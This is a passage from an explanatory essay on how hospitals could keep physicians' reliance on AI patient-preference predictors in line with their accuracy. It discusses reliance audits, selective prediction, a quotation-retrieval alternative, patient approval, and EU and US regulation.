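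Concealment is therefore the more serious difference. One influential account in the encyclopedia defines manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Mrs. Doyle's physician can allow for the son's fear of losing his mother because she knows about it, but she can't allow for a threshold, a missing message or a leading question that she has never seen. People can conceal their motives too, but a physician has had a lifetime of practice at suspecting hidden motives.

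The evidence on apparent objectivity is mixed. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (2022), clinicians gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from another clinician. That clinician belonged to a different profession, though, so some of the gap may reflect how professions regard each other. By contrast, in a small comparison by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which medical answers came from AI rated them lower than doctors' answers, while others who didn't know rated the two about the same. Both studies concerned medical facts, on which physicians have their own expertise. Neither tested how much authority physicians would give to an AI's account of what a patient wants.

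## What could keep reliance in line with accuracy

To keep physicians' reliance in line with a predictor's accuracy, hospitals could change what they test beforehand, what the screen shows, or when the physician sees it. Similar changes have had mixed results elsewhere. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted right AI advice and rejected wrong advice. The changes tested helped in seven studies, did harm in five, and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so the benefits may not carry over to physicians.

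### Figures for the decision at hand

The easiest change would be to replace the 85% in small type with a more specific figure, such as how often the system is right when it predicts that a woman in her seventies would refuse dialysis. In the earlier example, a physician who saw the specific figure would know that 29% of predicted refusals were wrong, even though the system's overall accuracy was 85%.

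Accuracy figures for specific groups are less precise because they come from fewer people. Suppose a developer tested the system on 400 people and it was right about 340 of them, or 85%. The 95% interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with that result, runs from 81% to 88%. If only 20 of the 400 were older women with a predicted refusal, and the system was right about 17 of them, its accuracy for that group is also 85%, but the interval runs from 64% to 95%.

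To estimate an accuracy *a* to within a margin *m*, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

people. For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, that is 246 people. Separate figures for four groups of patients would take almost 1,000 people, and more if the developer also separated predicted refusals from predicted acceptances.

A wide interval might at least stop a physician from treating 85% as settled, but there is little evidence on how physicians would use one. Stated figures have had modest effects on reliance, and the analogies He and colleagues added to explain them did not help. The most encouraging result is the 7.6-point gain among physicians who saw a model's general accuracy together with a rating of each answer. Most of that gain may have come from the rating, because a physician can't use a figure for a whole group to identify which predictions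 in that group are wrong.

### Testing on patients who can still answer

A vendor's accuracy figure may not hold for a hospital's own patients. The hospital could check by asking people about to have major surgery what they would want if complications left them unconscious, then comparing their answers with predictions the system made from earlier records alone. Earp and colleagues propose the same kind of test for predictors in general.

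Local results might also influence physicians more than a vendor's figure, since observed accuracy changed people's reliance much more than stated accuracy did in the speed-dating experiments. Half-hour conversations with 246 patients would take about 123 hours of staff time. Each conversation also leaves a record of what the patient wants, so if she later loses capacity, her physician can read her answer and may not need the prediction.

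The test has the same limits as any test based on imagined situations, and the hospital would have to repeat it whenever the developer replaced the model. Good results could also make physicians less careful, as happened to people in the study by Jones and colleagues when an adviser's successes were confirmed.

### Recording people's own judgment first

A hospital could require the physician and the son to write down what they think Mrs. Doyle would want before they see the prediction. The son's answer would then be independent evidence, whereas if he had already read "75% probability she would decline dialysis", his agreement might only repeat the prediction.

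Having people record their own answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't prevent over-reliance. Sim and colleagues built this step into their Singapore prototype partly to keep people from trusting the system too much, but participants still accepted the system's recommendation in 9 of the 19 cases where it contradicted the choice they had just recorded. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used the same safeguard, so the mixed results come mostly from studies that already had it. Too few experiments showed the advice first to measure how much the order matters.

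Writing down an answer takes a minute or two, but it may make people defend that answer. The dermatologists described earlier mostly kept their own answers, even when the AI was right.

The most reliable benefit of recording physicians' answers before they see the AI's is the data. A hospital needs these first answers to tell whether a physician followed the AI or already agreed with it. If patients can also supply the correct answers, the hospital can run an audit.

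Suppose a hospital audits 100 yes-or-no predictions from its local test. The clinicians record an answer, see the AI's, and give a final answer.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clinicians right at first | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Clinicians disagreed with the AI at first | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Clinicians switched to the AI's answer | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Clinicians right in the end | 68 | 4 | 72 |

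The clinicians' accuracy rose from 60% to 72%, but they were not telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 18 of the 30 cases where it was right and 6 of the 10 where it was wrong, a rate of 60% for both. Switching at random in 60% of disagreements would, on average, have worked as well. Their accuracy improved only because the AI was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements.

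Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, analyse such results by comparing the final accuracy with that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Here the AI alone was more accurate, at 80%, so the clinicians did eight percentage points worse than if they had copied it every time.

Guo and colleagues also separate two reasons clinicians fell short. Clinicians who always knew when to switch would have adopted all 30 right answers, kept their own 10, and finished with 90 correct. If they had switched only 24 times, but only in the right cases, they would have finished with 84. So 6 of the 18 missing points come from switching too seldom, and the other 12 come from switching in the wrong cases.

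However, the 90% may be unattainable. Guo and colleagues compare people's performance with the best anyone could do with the same information, and perhaps nothing in the patients' records revealed which predictions were wrong. In that case, the best policy would be to switch every time and accept 80%.

Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for the two kinds of loss. People who misjudge an AI's overall accuracy may need to see its test results, while people who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones may need a better display or a reason to stop and think. In this audit, a persuasive accuracy figure could raise the clinicians' accuracy from 72% to 80% if it led them to switch to the AI's answer every time they disagreed with it. But they would then get wrong all 10 cases in which they had been right and the AI wrong.

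The audit's switch rate when the AI was wrong is based on only ten cases, so its 95% interval is wide, running from about 31% to 83%. The hospital would need more than 900 cases to measure that rate to within ten points.

### Letting the system decline to answer

If clinicians can't spot the wrong predictions, the system could withhold the doubtful ones. Engineers call this *selective prediction*, and they usually assume that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as she would have without any AI.

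*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The clinicians chose treatments for three patients without AI. For the next six, an AI system rated the likelihood of each condition. One group saw every rating. For the other group, the researchers hid all the wrong ratings and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table shows the results for conditions whose ratings the researchers had marked for hiding.

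| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated when not needed | Untreated when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong rating shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Rating withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the AI's incorrect ratings eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more of the treatments that patients needed. They seem to have taken a missing rating as a sign that the condition was absent, although each had ticked a box confirming that it was not. They may also have focused on the conditions that had a visible rating. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had. Practice might therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

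Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop from 62%. On the other hand, the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong rating. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would hide some right predictions and show some wrong ones.

A system that predicts patients' wishes might have a similar effect if it declined to answer about dialysis. If it predicted that Mrs. Doyle would want resuscitation but left the dialysis line blank, her physician might mistake the blank for a reason not to start dialysis, and she could die without it. Nobody has tested whether physicians would make this mistake.

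Declining to answer also helps only if people do better than the system on the cases it declines. They may not, because patients whose wishes are hard for the system to predict may well be hard for their families to predict too. Suppose a system would be right about 80 of 100 patients, and it declines to answer for the 40 where its confidence is lowest. It might be right about 54 of the remaining 60, or 90%, which means it would have been right about 26 of the 40 it declined. If physicians and relatives are right about only 24 of those 40, the total falls from 80 to 78.

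### Showing the patient's own words

Beatrice Marchegiani of the University of Oxford would show the physician what the patient wrote instead of a prediction. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani argues that a P4 can both predict accurately and reflect the patient's values only if the patient's messages and records contain something directly relevant to the decision.

If the patient's records contain something relevant, the P4 is unnecessary, because the physician could read the original. The original is also better evidence, since fine-tuning discards the date of a message, the person she sent it to, and whether she was joking. If the records contain nothing relevant, the P4 is unhelpful. It fills the gap with general patterns from its earlier training, as a P3 would, but its output still appears to be about her in particular. A reader can't tell whether an answer came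 from her records or from those general patterns, because no reliable method traces a fine-tuned model's answer back to a particular message.

Marchegiani thinks conflicting evidence is the most realistic case, and gives the example of Alice, who has severe brain damage after a car crash. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this to her family. She had recently told a close friend that she was having doubts. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the view she expressed most often, even if she no longer held it.

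The proposed alternative, a *Patient Preference Retriever*, works like a search engine. Software splits the patient's messages and records into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clinician enters a question, and a language model turns it into two opposing statements, such as "I want dialysis" and "I do not want dialysis". The software finds the passages closest in meaning to each statement and shows the clinician two lists of exact quotations, with dates, sources and links.

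For Mrs. Doyle, the search might find both her complaint that dialysis took three of Frank's days and her message about the hat for the wedding. Because the search always looks for evidence on both sides, a leading question would have less effect than it did on the invented P4 in the previous section.

Sorting the quotations still requires interpretation. In Marchegiani's illustration, the list against life support includes the patient's registration as an organ donor, and the list in favour includes a remark that faith is a big part of who she is. Neither is strong evidence of what she would want. The layout could also mislead. If the software returns the three closest passages for each side, a woman who wrote 40 messages against dialysis and three in favour would appear evenly divided.

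Marchegiani acknowledges that exact quotations are worse for privacy. A search for views on life support might reveal an affair to the patient's husband, or expose what a friend told her in confidence. Someone bound by confidentiality could review the results first, but that takes time. Families may also find two conflicting lists harder to act on than one answer. Marchegiani considers the conflict a strength because the patient's views were mixed, but Mrs. Doyle's physician still has to decide today.

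Earp and colleagues finished their 2026 review before Marchegiani's paper appeared, but the review suggests how they would reply. They would probably deny that a P4 has to hide its evidence, since in their example the system cites John's dated email as its reason. They regard the risk that a model will fall back on general patterns as a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning affects the model. They also point out that a P4 could analyse far more material than a relative could remember. Many small signs might together indicate a preference that no single message states. Experiments would have to test whether this works, and they quote another commentator's advice, "let's build them and find out".

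The reply about the email is a partial concession to Marchegiani's point. A physician who reads that John wrote to Jack in 1990 needs to see the email, because the model might have invented it, and the retriever is the component that finds it. The two designs could be combined. In a footnote to their 2024 proposal, Earp and colleagues mentioned a searchable store of the patient's material as a possible addition to the P4.

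The reply about small signs is stronger, but little evidence supports it. Marchegiani points out that in the experiment with 1,052 interviews, the models could read each person's transcript when they answered. That is different from fine-tuning a model on years of emails, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate a P4 would be. Marchegiani accepts that a P4 might predict well even without direct evidence, but thinks it would have to be much more accurate than the retriever to justify the loss of transparency.

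A fair comparison of the retriever and the P4 would have to measure people's decisions, because the retriever makes no prediction and so has no accuracy of its own. Researchers could give some physicians the retriever's lists, some the P4's prediction and some neither, then compare the physicians' answers with those of patients who can still state their wishes. Such a trial would also show whether quotations help physicians reject a wrong answer, which is the main reason to expect the retriever to improve reliance.

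### Approval by the patient in advance

Patients could check their own predictors while they are well. In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya propose a living will prepared with a P4. The patient would consent to its use and then confirm that the resulting document fits her values. Earp and colleagues welcome a similar suggestion from Ballantyne and Style, in which the P4 fills in an advance directive for the patient to edit and approve.

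The patient's approval would change the status of the prediction. The ethicist Marco Annoni argues that correctly identifying a patient's preference doesn't respect her autonomy unless she expressed it through some act of self-determination. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* that respect for autonomy comes in degrees, and that following her inferred values is better than ignoring them. Both sides should prefer an approved prediction to an unapproved one. Funer and Hempeler explain that a deliberate statement outranks even a very accurate prediction because it is better evidence of what the patient wants and is also a decision she has made.

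If Mrs. Doyle had approved the line about dialysis, her physician would no longer need to ask how accurate the predictor is on that question. Her reviews could also help the physician judge predictions on other questions. If she had reviewed 20 predictions in March and corrected three, the screen could show that record instead of the 85% accuracy measured in other people. Twenty answers are too few for a precise figure, but they would measure the predictor's accuracy for her.

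People may approve the system's draft too easily, as the nine reversals in the Singapore prototype suggest. As with clinicians, the safeguard is to have the patient answer before she sees the draft. But by then she has more or less written her own directive. Marchegiani makes this objection to versions of the P4 that learn from people's explicit answers about treatment, and would instead spend the time helping them complete a directive.

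Earp and colleagues answer that campaigns for advance directives have had limited success for decades. They cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. More people might complete a directive if a P4 drafted it for them. But if physicians don't act on directives that patients wrote themselves, they may not act on ones drafted by software either.

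The patient would also have to repeat the review as her health and opinions changed and whenever the developer updated the model, since her approval of one version doesn't cover the next. None of this would help someone like Mrs. Doyle, who lost capacity before anyone asked her.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates accuracy claims for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires developers to state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to describe circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard the output.

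These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed them, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

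A preference predictor may not belong to either group. The Act's list includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but it doesn't mention predicting a patient's wishes. The later date covers medical devices, which need a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. A developer could argue that estimating what a patient wants is neither. The rules for medical software may also change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend both the medical-device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

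Even if the duties apply, a physician on a night shift is unlikely to open the instructions for use. The Act also doesn't define what counts as a correct prediction of a patient's wish, so a developer could declare a figure like the Singapore prototype's 86.7% if the instructions disclosed the method. The chest X-ray experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias may not prevent it.

American law puts more weight on whether clinicians can check the reasoning. Under a 2016 statute, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A retriever that links to a dated email could meet this condition more easily than a fine-tuned model. The exemption applies only to software for professionals,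 so it would not cover a version designed for Mrs. Doyle's son.

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned in its 2022 guidance on these conditions that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when the user has little time. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026. FDA guidance does not bind developers, and the statute does not require exempt software to state its accuracy.
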